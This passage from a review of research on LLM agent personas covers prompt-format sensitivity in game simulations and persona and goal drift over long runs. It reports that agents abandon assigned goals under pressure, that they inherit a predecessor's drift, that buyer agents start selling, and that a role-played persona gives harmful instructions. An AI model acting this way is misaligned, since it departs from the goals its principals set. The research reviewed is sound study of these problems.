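The numbers are the share of dialogues that ended in agreement. Only agreeableness raised this share in both tasks, and that persona's description included the word "cooperative". All the rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be if each came from ten dialogues, so the small reversals could easily be due to chance.

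Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the variation as adaptation, since people also express their traits differently at a party and in a dispute. It is reasonable to expect this of a persona, because an extroverted agent shouldn't be chatty throughout a negotiation. But the experiment didn't compare the agents with people in the same dialogues, so it can't distinguish adaptation from a persona having unpredictable effects.

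Models' descriptions of their own personalities also change with the setting, and the agent framework can affect how much. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models, for example, that they were in a bar or had just lost their job, and then gave them a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points in some locations, on a scale that goes up to 60. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. These results are for the models' default personalities and cover only what the models said about themselves.

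### Newer models and concrete preferences

Leading models can act on a persona very reliably if its traits are concrete. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 2,460 tasks. Each task depends on one or more traits hidden among hundreds of other details in a profile. For instance, a vegan has to choose dinner, but the task doesn't mention veganism. The same choice comes in four forms: a questionnaire, a chat in which an assistant keeps suggesting fish or meat, a restaurant website and a desktop app. Software usually checks the result, such as the contents of the final order.

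Gemini 3.8 Flash fully passed 84.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. Reviewers had rejected tasks that an agent could pass without using the persona, so guessing is unlikely to explain these scores.

When the same situation appeared in all four forms, models passed all four only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues interpret this as fragility across media, but the lower rates could come mostly from ordinary errors adding up, without the persona losing its influence in any particular medium. A model that passed each form 84.7% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all four only $0.847^4 \approx 51\%$ of the time.

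These results are compatible with the three-story experiment because they test something different. The vegan faces the same dinner each time, and only the medium changes. Being vegan also determines which dishes to order, whereas a methodical detective could still choose to read, talk or test. Over half of the benchmark's tasks concern interests, and few test a broad disposition over anything like a long investigation. It would be useful to run Wang and colleagues' three games on the same leading models.

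### Choosing a persona in advance

If some personas carry over better than others, a developer might try to pick those before deploying an agent in a new setting. Wang and colleagues propose running all the personas in at least two stories, calculating each one's index from those stories alone, and using only the personas with the highest indices in the new story.

They tested this by training classifiers again. Accuracy in the new story was higher with the five selected personas than with all ten in each of the nine combinations of model and story, by an average of 12.0 percentage points.

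Most of this gain probably comes from having fewer personas to tell apart. A classifier that always names the same persona scores 10% with ten personas, and 20% with five if that persona is one of them.

| Personas kept | Reported gain | Gain from always naming one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.4 points | 23.3 points |
| 5 | 12.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 7 | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |

In a related test, random sets of five personas reached only 13.1%. That low score seems to support the method, but it might also arise if the classifiers could still name any of the ten personas, because a random set would often leave out the one they tended to name, the conversational persona. Classifiers trained on GPT-OSS's behaviour in the mansion recognised 46.7% of its IT sessions, which is too high to explain this way.

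Wang and colleagues also report that adding the kitchen game hardly changed the ranking of personas (rank correlation 0.952). But three of the six correlations in the new index are also in the old one, so the two rankings were bound to be similar.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for choosing in advance in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They wanted simulated players to match real ones. They had a language model read the records of people who had taken part in economic experiments and score each person on features such as how sharply they stopped contributing after others behaved badly. They then tried the features in simulations, kept the most useful one for each type of game, and tested it against new participants playing under different rules.

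On their scale, 0 is the score of an uninformed guess and 100 is about the score a second group of people would get.

| Game | Selected feature | No profile | With the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | Gives less after others behave badly | −1.0 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining among three players | Proposes large packages of chips | 40.5 | 77.5 |
| Requesting a number for money | Responds to the payoffs | 12.2 | 73.5 |

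Profiles with every available feature, up to 30, did no better than these single-feature profiles. The first two features describe what a person does in the game, much like an anchor, and each profile also quoted evidence from the person's record. Telling the simulated players how readily they made promises about future contributions sounds just as relevant, but it made the shared-pot simulations less accurate.

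In the number game, the selected feature improved the overall spread of requests across groups of similar rules, but simulations without a profile better predicted requests under a particular set of payoffs.

Moving a profile to a different game was a harder test than changing the rules of its own game. Profiles from the shared-pot and bargaining games still improved simulations of the number game, but the best profile from the number game lowered the score in the shared-pot game from −1.0 to −68.0. Na and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the records, since a single number provides much less information about a person than many rounds of contributions. The number-game profile had worked well under new rules in its own game, but that success did not predict how badly it would do in the shared-pot game.

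## How wording and format change the result

An agent's behaviour can change when only the layout of its prompt changes. By 2024, studies that Ye and colleagues cite had shown that formatting and the order of options could alter a model's answers to single questions. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported similar tests on whole simulations, in which agents react to each other over many rounds. Rewriting a persona as a list turned near-constant cooperation into frequent defection with some models but made little difference with others. Some findings from other simulations have largely held after rewording.

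### One persona in three layouts

Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs described earlier (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one player defects). Both copies received the same persona in one of three layouts:

- Two sentences of prose describe a strategic participant focused on its long-term payoff. They tell it to study its opponent for exploitable patterns and adjust its strategy to gain an advantage while staying competitive.
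- A list headed "Persona profile" contains four short commands: maximise your long-term payoff, study the opponent for exploitable patterns, adjust strategy to gain advantage, and stay strategic and competitive.
- A table contains the same four commands, each next to a label (goal, observation focus, strategy and style).

The results below are changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, with 30 runs per layout.

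| Model | From prose to list | From prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose layout and 23.0% with the list layout. Its earnings fell from about 3.0 to 1.5 points per round, although both layouts gave it the goal of maximising its payoff. Neither result is an obvious failure to follow the prompt, because mutual cooperation pays more, but defecting throughout is the equilibrium outcome when agents know that the game will last ten rounds, as these did. This is a problem for research on cooperation, since which result appeared depended on the layout.

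The prose and the list may not mean the same thing. Both tell the agent to study its opponent and adjust its strategy, but the prose only describes the agent as focused on its payoff, while the list commands it to maximise that payoff. "Staying competitive" is a side condition in the prose but part of a separate command in the list, and a model could take that command as a reason to beat its opponent rather than just earn points.

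That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.2, because the table repeats the list's four commands word for word and GPT-5.2 still cooperated 97.0% of the time when given the table. The difference must come from the layout or the labels. Perhaps the label "style" turns "stay strategic and competitive" into a remark about manner. The list and the table had the same effect on Gemini, which could be due to their shared wording or to a reaction to anything that isn't prose. The experiment didn't test the original two sentences on separate lines with dashes in front, which would have isolated the effect of layout.

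The software also recorded a defection if it couldn't read an action from an agent's reply after one retry. A layout that produced more unreadable replies would therefore make agents seem less cooperative. Ye and colleagues don't report how often this happened with each layout.

### Game framing and memory layout

Ye and colleagues then kept the prose persona and changed other parts of the prompt. They described the game in standard terms, in moral terms (cooperate fairly, or exploit the other person for personal gain) or in terms of risk. In a separate test, they presented the record of earlier rounds as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The numbers below are the largest differences in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

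| Model | Game framing | Memory layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, these effects are much smaller than those of persona layout. The small effect of framing is surprising, because framing changes more than the form of the text. Describing defection as exploitation gives the agent a moral reason to avoid it, and this version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard version. The risk version describes cooperation as "safer but vulnerable", although cooperating is the only choice that can earn 0 points.

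The 19.3-point rise also points to an effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Cooperation with the standard description can't have been above 80.7%, or it couldn't have risen that much. Yet the same prose persona produced 98.2% cooperation in the layout experiment, which also described the game in neutral terms. Two neutral descriptions of the same game therefore gave results at least 17.5 points apart. One possible reason is that the standard description in the framing test ends with an instruction to maximise total points, whereas the instruction in the layout test is to choose a "reasonable action".

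Memory layout had a statistically significant effect only on GPT-5.2. Gemini's 13.8-point difference was more than twice as large but not significant, so its runs must have varied much more. Thirty runs were too few to tell whether memory layout affects Gemini.

### When interaction amplifies the effect

To find out whether interaction makes sensitivity to layout better or worse, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one (tit for tat) cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. If $\Delta_o$ is the change in the cooperation rate against program $o$, the sensitivity against fixed opponents is the average size of the four changes:

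$$S^{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o}\left|\Delta_o\right|$$

Amplification is the sensitivity between two copies of the model minus this average:

$$A = S^{\text{LLM}} - S^{\text{fixed}}$$

For GPT-5.2, changing the format from prose to a list gives a difference of $0.752 - 0.271 = 0.481$ (95% interval 0.327 to 0.622). A negative value means that interaction dampened the effect.

| Model | Prose/list, fixed opponents | Prose/list, two copies | Prose/list, amplification | Prose/table, amplification |
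|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | +0.022 |

Retaliation can explain the amplification. An extra defection against another agent may provoke retaliation, then retaliation for that, until neither player cooperates, whereas a program that always cooperates never retaliates. The published averages fit this account. GPT-5.2's earnings and cooperation rate with the list imply that the two copies made the same choice in over 90% of rounds, compared with about 65% if each had cooperated independently 23% of the time. The width of the confidence interval also implies that cooperation rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, so some pairs probably settled into cooperation and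 others into defection.

But the last column shows that amplification can vary within the same model. For GPT-5.2, changing from prose to a table had a large effect against fixed opponents (0.589) and almost none between copies (0.012).

An earlier paper on the same simulations, published in May, gives more detail on the fixed opponents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with the table earned 2.00 points per round more than agents with the prose when the opponent always cooperated. This is the largest possible difference, since defecting against this opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The agents with the table must therefore have defected in practically every round, and the agents with the prose in practically none. Defecting against a partner who never retaliates while cooperating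 with one who might is a sensible way to maximise a payoff, so the table arguably produced the most strategic agent of the three.

How that agent distinguished its partners is less clear. It defected against the unconditional cooperator from the first round, before seeing any moves. Against a copy of itself, it must have cooperated in at least 70% of first rounds to reach its overall rate of 97.0%. The most likely clue is the wording of the prompts. When the opponent is a program, the prompt describes it as following a fixed policy unknown to the agent. When the opponent is a copy, the prompt describes it as a model-driven player with the same prompt framing, and an agent might reason that such a player will choose as it does. The amplification measure therefore mixes the effect of interaction with the effect of describing the opponent differently. Using the same description in both settings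 would separate the two effects.

### Who replies to whom

The second simulation in the October paper had 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a small social network for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed stance, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. In each round, active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues wanted to know how far the agents would form echo chambers, interacting mainly with others who shared their stance.

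They used two measures. The simpler one is the share $H$ of replies and reposts that stay within a stance group. The other, stance assortativity, corrects this for the share $E$ that would stay within groups by chance, given how active and how popular each group is:

$$r = \frac{H - E}{1 - E}$$

A value of 1 means agents interact only with their own group, and 0 means they interact with it no more than expected by chance. The table shows the effect of writing each agent's profile as prose instead of a list.

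| Model | Within-group share | Stance assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −5.1 points | −0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.3 points | −0.035 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.0 points | −0.002 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +7.2 points | −0.023 |

The last two assortativity results are not significant. DeepSeek's agents interacted more within their groups but were no more assortative. This can happen if replies concentrate on a popular group, because chance alone then produces more contact within that group.

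With GPT-5.2, the layout affected whom agents addressed but not what kind of action they took. In matched runs, the same agent took the same kind of action in the same round 99.7% of the time, but chose the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time. Checking only the kinds of action would have missed this change. The 55.1% is hard to interpret by itself, though, because one different post changes what other agents see later. Two runs with the same layout would therefore also differ, and there is no same-layout comparison to show by how much.

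The two profiles differ in how they express an agent's stance as well as in layout. The list gives it as a number from −2 to 2, with a key, while the prose puts it into words. If a model handles the number badly, stance might affect its output less with the list than with the prose.

Changing the simulated situation had more consistent effects than changing the layout. When Ye and colleagues raised each agent's chance of being active in a round from 30% to 50%, assortativity rose in all four models, by 0.068 to 0.108. Changing the layout to prose reduced contact within groups for two models and increased it for the other two. But for GPT-5.2, the layout changed assortativity almost three times as much as activity did.

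The social-network results for GPT-5.2 also changed between the two papers, while the persona-layout effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma was stable, at 76 points in May and 75.2 in October. In May, Ye and colleagues reported that showing agents ten posts instead of five increased assortativity by 0.030, a significant effect, and that activity made no significant difference. In October, the number of posts had an effect of only 0.001, and the effect of activity was significant. A different statistical test can't explain this, because the average differences themselves changed. The October figures are the revised ones, but the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any small effect in this simulation.

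### Small edits to a simulated epidemic

Some edits to a prompt have almost no effect. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated an epidemic in an invented town of 100 people. Every day, ChatGPT decided for each resident whether they would stay at home. The prompt gave the resident's name, age, personality traits and job, any symptoms, and the share of the town that had caught the virus the day before. The table shows how each edit changed the share of residents who went out, at the same level of new infections.

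| Edit | Change in share going out |
|---|---|
| Resident "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it | −1.5 points |
| Resident "learns about" the virus instead of "knows about" it | −10 points |
| Resident works despite having enough savings, instead of to support themselves | +9 points |
| All residents have women's names | 0 points |
| Half the residents are called Jose and half Maria | −2 points |

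Only the edits about learning and savings had significant effects. Williams and Hosseinichimeh had predicted that "learns" would make residents more cautious because it implies fresh news. The effect may be stronger than they intended, because residents get the same prompt every day and so "learn about" the virus again each time. Many researchers would probably have treated the two verbs as interchangeable.

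The savings edit changed the agents' situation, not just the wording of the prompt. Williams and Hosseinichimeh expected agents with savings to stay at home, but these agents went out more. Their suggested explanation is that someone who works without needing the money must enjoy it. Behaviour was therefore sensitive to the prompt, but the edit did not control the direction of the change.

Each condition had only five runs, and the regression treats each day as a separate observation, which probably overstates the significance of the two positive results. The finding about names doesn't depend on this, because the estimated effects were small as well as non-significant. But every resident also had a list of personality traits, so names might matter more in a prompt that says little else about a person. The model is also old. The paper appeared in August 2026 but gives running costs from June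 2023, which suggests it tested a version of ChatGPT from about that time.

### Stable conclusions, unstable rates

A change of wording can shift a study's numbers a lot without changing its broad conclusion. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents the files of an invented public service, such as a hospital's staffing records, with instructions as open as "Do what you want." Across ten models, agents read the records in 97% of these runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. When the instructions explicitly asked for a summary, that share was 86.0%.

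A further test tried four rewordings of "Do what you want." on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ten runs per wording in each of four scenarios. The type of output didn't change. When Llama wrote files, they were always boilerplate, while Qwen's contained facts that matched the records. But the share of runs in which Llama produced something ranged from 30% to 100%. In the education scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another.

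Some of this variation occurs even when the wording stays the same. When Kozachek and Srivastava reran the original prompt in one scenario with the same 15 seeds, Llama's rate went from 53% to 100%. That shift is as large as the biggest one they had found by rewording the prompt in that scenario. A change from 8 of 15 runs to all 15 would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison, so something about the hosted model may have changed between the two batches.

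Comparing two rewordings with each other gives better evidence. Averaged over the four scenarios, Llama produced something in 42.5% of runs when told "No task has been assigned to you" and in 80% when told "There is currently no task for you to complete". The second sentence gave the higher rate in every scenario, and with 40 runs per wording, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. So wording did matter, even though both sentences mean that the model has no task.

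Findings about the direction of an effect seem to hold up better than rates when the wording of a prompt changes. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) studied how many others must adopt something before an agent does. They gave five models the demographic profiles of real participants and had them choose between energy policies or messaging apps, after telling them how many peers supported or used each one. In both experiments, all five models needed less peer support than people did. Feng and colleagues describe this result as robust to the alternative prompts they tested.

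The size of the effect varied much more. In the energy experiment, peer support accounted for 51.1% of the weight in GPT-3.5's choices, 29.5% in Claude Haiku 4.5's and 11.8% in GPT-5 mini's, compared with 13.0% for people. Feng and colleagues used the results to simulate how adoption spreads through a network. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of the network, support for the policies rose by a factor of 1.14 and adoption of the apps by a factor of 2.22. The finding that such agents speed up adoption is more reliable than either multiplier.

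The same paraphrases can also matter in one study and hardly at all in another. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* compares three wordings of one agent design. They differ in their opening ("You have been recruited" instead of "You are participating"), their task instructions and the layout of the demographic details. The table gives the range of their scores, out of 100, for agreement with human findings.

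| Model | Numerical estimates | Comfort with campus drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 2.4 points | 6.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 points | 13.3 points |

DeepSeek V3.2 had both the smallest and the largest range, so calling it robust or fragile in general would be misleading. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the scoring. The drinking study has only three scored hypotheses, so if one switched from clear agreement with people to clear disagreement, the study's score would move by up to 33 points. Such extreme scores are common in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses*, where 25% of individual tests scored above 90 and 31% below 10.

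### What makes a result fragile

When wording or format changes, conclusions about the direction of an effect or the type of output hold more often than exact rates do, partly because they are less specific. Llama's rate can vary from 30% to 100% without changing the conclusion that its files are boilerplate. But whether GPT-5.2 cooperates more than 50% of the time still depends on whether the format is prose or a list.

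The size of the edit probably matters too. The harmless change in the epidemic replaced two words with three in a long prompt, while the persona layouts changed nearly everything the agent read about itself. Yang and colleagues found that more extensive paraphrasing changed more answers to a medical question. But the one-word edit "learns" had a clear effect, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to the effect when one of them adds new information.

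The effect of wording and format probably also depends on how close an agent is to being undecided. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment ran at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates small preferences. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning first gives "cooperate" a 60% probability at temperature 1, and a new layout lowers this to 40%. At temperature 0.3, the same change takes cooperation from 79% to 21%. Retaliation between agents could widen the gap further. Ye and colleagues don't report the probabilities behind the choices, so this remains a guess about their results, but it would be easy to test by repeating the game at several temperatures.

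There is too little evidence to rank these factors. The results that changed with wording or format and the results that stayed stable come from different models, tasks and years, and no experiment applies the same edits to both kinds of task. Ye and colleagues used only one persona and one version of each layout, so their results don't show whether lists in general make GPT-5.2 defect or only the list they tested. None of the experiments includes a leading model as of December 2026. GPT-5.2 was among the most sensitive models tested, so the results don't suggest that newer models are less sensitive.

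The risk for Hartmann's depends on whether Northgate also uses an agent. If Northgate publishes fixed prices, a reformatted persona may change a few of the buyer's decisions. If Northgate uses an agent, each side reacts to the other, as in the games where the list did the most damage. In that case, Hartmann's should test the buyer against another agent, with the persona written both as prose and as a list, and deploy the exact text it tested, because changing the persona to bullet points afterwards would create an untested prompt.

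## Whether a role and a goal last through a long run

Hartmann's buyer has to work for twelve months. The prompt the company tested will stay at the top of the model's input, but by spring hundreds of quotes, messages and orders will come after it. Drift is a gradual departure from the assigned role or goal as a run gets longer. In experiments, personas fade over long conversations, and the model's behaviour mostly moves towards what it would be without one. Newer models keep to a stated goal much better, but several abandon it when they take over from an agent that has already abandoned it.

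### Asking the same question again

An agent's replies may change during a conversation just because the subject has changed. Researchers therefore ask the agent the same test question, called a probe, at several points. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with the probe and had the agent answer again. The probe never entered the real conversation, so it couldn't remind the agent of its role.

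One study used 100 system prompts, each written so that code could check whether a model was following it. For "Always reply in French", the test question was about visiting London, and the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably by imitating the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt within eight rounds. Newer models have long since replaced both.

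Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism. To produce a token, each attention head in the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the system prompt has $n$ tokens, its share of the attention is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}$$

In the attention head they plotted, from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, this share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply between replies. If the longer text were simply diluting it, the share would have fallen during each reply too.

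To test the idea, they raised the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scaled down the other weights. At $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The agent kept to its prompt better, but strong versions of the change lowered its score on a general knowledge test. This is some evidence for the explanation, but extra attention would probably make a model follow an instruction better even if the drift had another cause.

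### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested much longer conversations with seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and also ran without a persona. Half of the dialogues were interviews about the character ("What is your favorite book or author?"), and the other half used requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

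Each dialogue had just over 100 rounds. The experimenters cut each one off at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue, and gave the model the same test questions after each version. The longest dialogue had about 110,000 tokens, which fit in the models' context windows, so no model had lost its persona prompt.

As the dialogues went on, the models showed less of their characters' knowledge and way of speaking, and they mentioned more often that they were language models. This happened faster in the task dialogues. The personality in the answers moved away from the character's and towards that of the same model without a persona, and the number of word patterns that distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one fell by 41%. Losing the role also made the models safer with harmful requests. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, explained how to hurt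 someone at the start but refused after 102 rounds.

The runs without a persona also help to separate the loss of a role from a general decline. In late rounds of the task dialogues, models followed general instructions worse with or without a persona, so the persona can't be the only cause. (The judge model agreed poorly with a human on these answers, with a kappa of 0.12, so the decline itself is uncertain.)

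Personas may fade faster in task dialogues partly because a few of the questions, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", invite the model to step out of character, and its answer then stays in the conversation history. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

### Steady answers, fading behaviour

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *Stable Personas*. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, then had each talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns. At three points, each model filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated its messages without seeing the persona. Both measures are scored from 0 to 36.

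| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports held steady while the behaviour faded. A questionnaire about symptoms brings up the persona's subject, and the persona is still in the system prompt, so the model can use it to answer. An ordinary conversation doesn't prompt the model to do so. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured personality, but they used open interview questions and a judge model, which is closer to the observers' ratings, so the two studies agree on behaviour.

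The observers' ratings probably understate the fading, because the observers read the whole conversation up to each point. If a rating is roughly an average over that text, the high persona would have scored 17.5 in the first six turns, 13.1 in the next six and 11.4 in the last six.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment from the same research group, rated each stretch of four turns separately. It used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, with high and moderate personas. Without reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 turns, a drop of 72%. The drop for the high persona in the earlier experiment was 20%, so newer models also drift from their personas.

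However, neither experiment replaced the conversation with fixed questions, so some of the decline may reflect changes in topic. A simulated student who has finished describing lessons and homework has fewer chances to seem inattentive.

### Profit against emissions

A goal is easier to track than a personality if every action either serves it or doesn't. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had a model manage an invented fund and gave it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent looked up data and bought or sold stocks. One group of stocks served the profit goal and the other served the emissions goal.

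If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

The baseline is the same agent with no pressure and no earlier history. If the baseline agent invests 80% in the right stocks and the tested agent invests 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures inaction, which is the failure to sell stocks left over from an earlier goal.

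In one test, an agent with either a profit goal or an emissions goal received emails and news articles for 30 quarters that pushed it towards the other goal but never ordered it to switch. When the prompt plainly stated the profit goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the emissions goal, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should completely ignore the other, removed most of the drift. The high scores are therefore not clear evidence that the agent forgot its goal. An agent told only to maximise profit might reasonably respond to a stakeholder who complains about pollution.

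In another test, where the length of the run mattered more, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. Longer periods of pursuing profit caused more drift from that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through its actions in all 240 runs. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

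To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with one equally long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have continued the pattern of their own earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not significant.

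The first result also doesn't refute the attention explanation, because Li and colleagues saw attention drop between replies rather than steadily with length, and the filler was only one message.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models. Under pressure alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 quarters. The experimenters then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted, and continue for ten quarters with the same system prompt. They measured drift from the current portfolio, so that an agent could recover fully:

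$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Uninvested money counts as half wrong, so an agent that buys nothing scores 0.5.

Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. The table compares this result with two other tests. In one, the experimenters reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters of the model's own trading. In the other, a user message contradicted the system prompt at the start.

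| Model, without extended thinking except GPT-5 | Recovers from GPT-4o mini's history | Adopts a reversed goal | Puts system prompt above user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Consistently | Yes | In all runs |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | More often than the models below |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | No | Rarely |

A model's skill at ranking instructions was thus a poor predictor of whether it would resist inherited drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on the ranking test but continued the drift it inherited. This may be because the system prompt conflicts with a user's instructions in the ranking test, whereas in an inherited history it conflicts with what look like the model's own past actions.

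Some of the apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks already held. The takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini history, and another history might have been easier or harder to resist.

Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to sort a queue of patients. Their assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the goal under this pressure, so whether resistance to drift is desirable depends on the goal.

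Inherited histories can also lower performance on ordinary tasks. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.1 on web shopping tasks by itself, 28.7 after taking over the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, and 37.0 when a summary replaced the full history. In travel planning, using a summary raised the score from 28.5 to 37.9, but the larger model alone scored 51.8. The remaining gap could come from mistakes that the summary preserved.

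If Hartmann's replaces its buyer's model halfway through the year, it should therefore test the new model both with the old model's record and with an empty one. A long record isn't always harmful, since Tosato and colleagues found that it made larger models' questionnaire answers more stable.

### Buyers who start selling

An agent can switch to the role of the agent it is talking to. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies in over 2,500 conversations. Some customers began to talk like the seller. One car buyer told the dealer, "I can include the backup camera for you", and named a price, which the dealer accepted. Another customer, running on o3, responded to a supplier's vague answer with a formal offer to sell 100,000 battery cells.

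Agents changed roles in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, and the change began at turn 7.6 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates and GPT-5 some of the lowest. Reasoning lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% without it to 32.7% at low effort and 32.9% at high effort. The experimenters looked for role changes only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal, so a count of completed deals would have missed the problem.

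Telling the customer that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's success didn't solve the problem either. But all three versions of the customer's prompt for hotel bookings also included "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which is an odd thing to tell a guest and may have caused some of the confusion. In medical consultations, where no one was buying or selling, most models never swapped roles.

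*SPASM* (2026) suggests that the format of the conversation record contributes to agents losing their roles. If both agents read the same transcript with fixed speaker labels, a model may continue its partner's lines as if they were its own. The paper proposes rewriting the record for each agent, with its own messages marked "self" and the other's marked "partner". *SPASM* also describes a feedback loop in which one agent slips and the other reads the slip and imitates it.

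Agents working together on a task can also drift from their roles. In a pilot analysis for *ATC* (2026), the further a turn strayed from the agent's own role, the more it tended to resemble another agent's role (a correlation of 0.76). *ATC* therefore checks each message against the sender's role and corrects it before the other agents read it.

Sticking too closely to a role can also cause problems. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent putting its own part of the work above the team's task as goal drift. For example, an agent that only collects quotes for Hartmann's might keep collecting them after the bakeries have run out of flour.

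### Reminders

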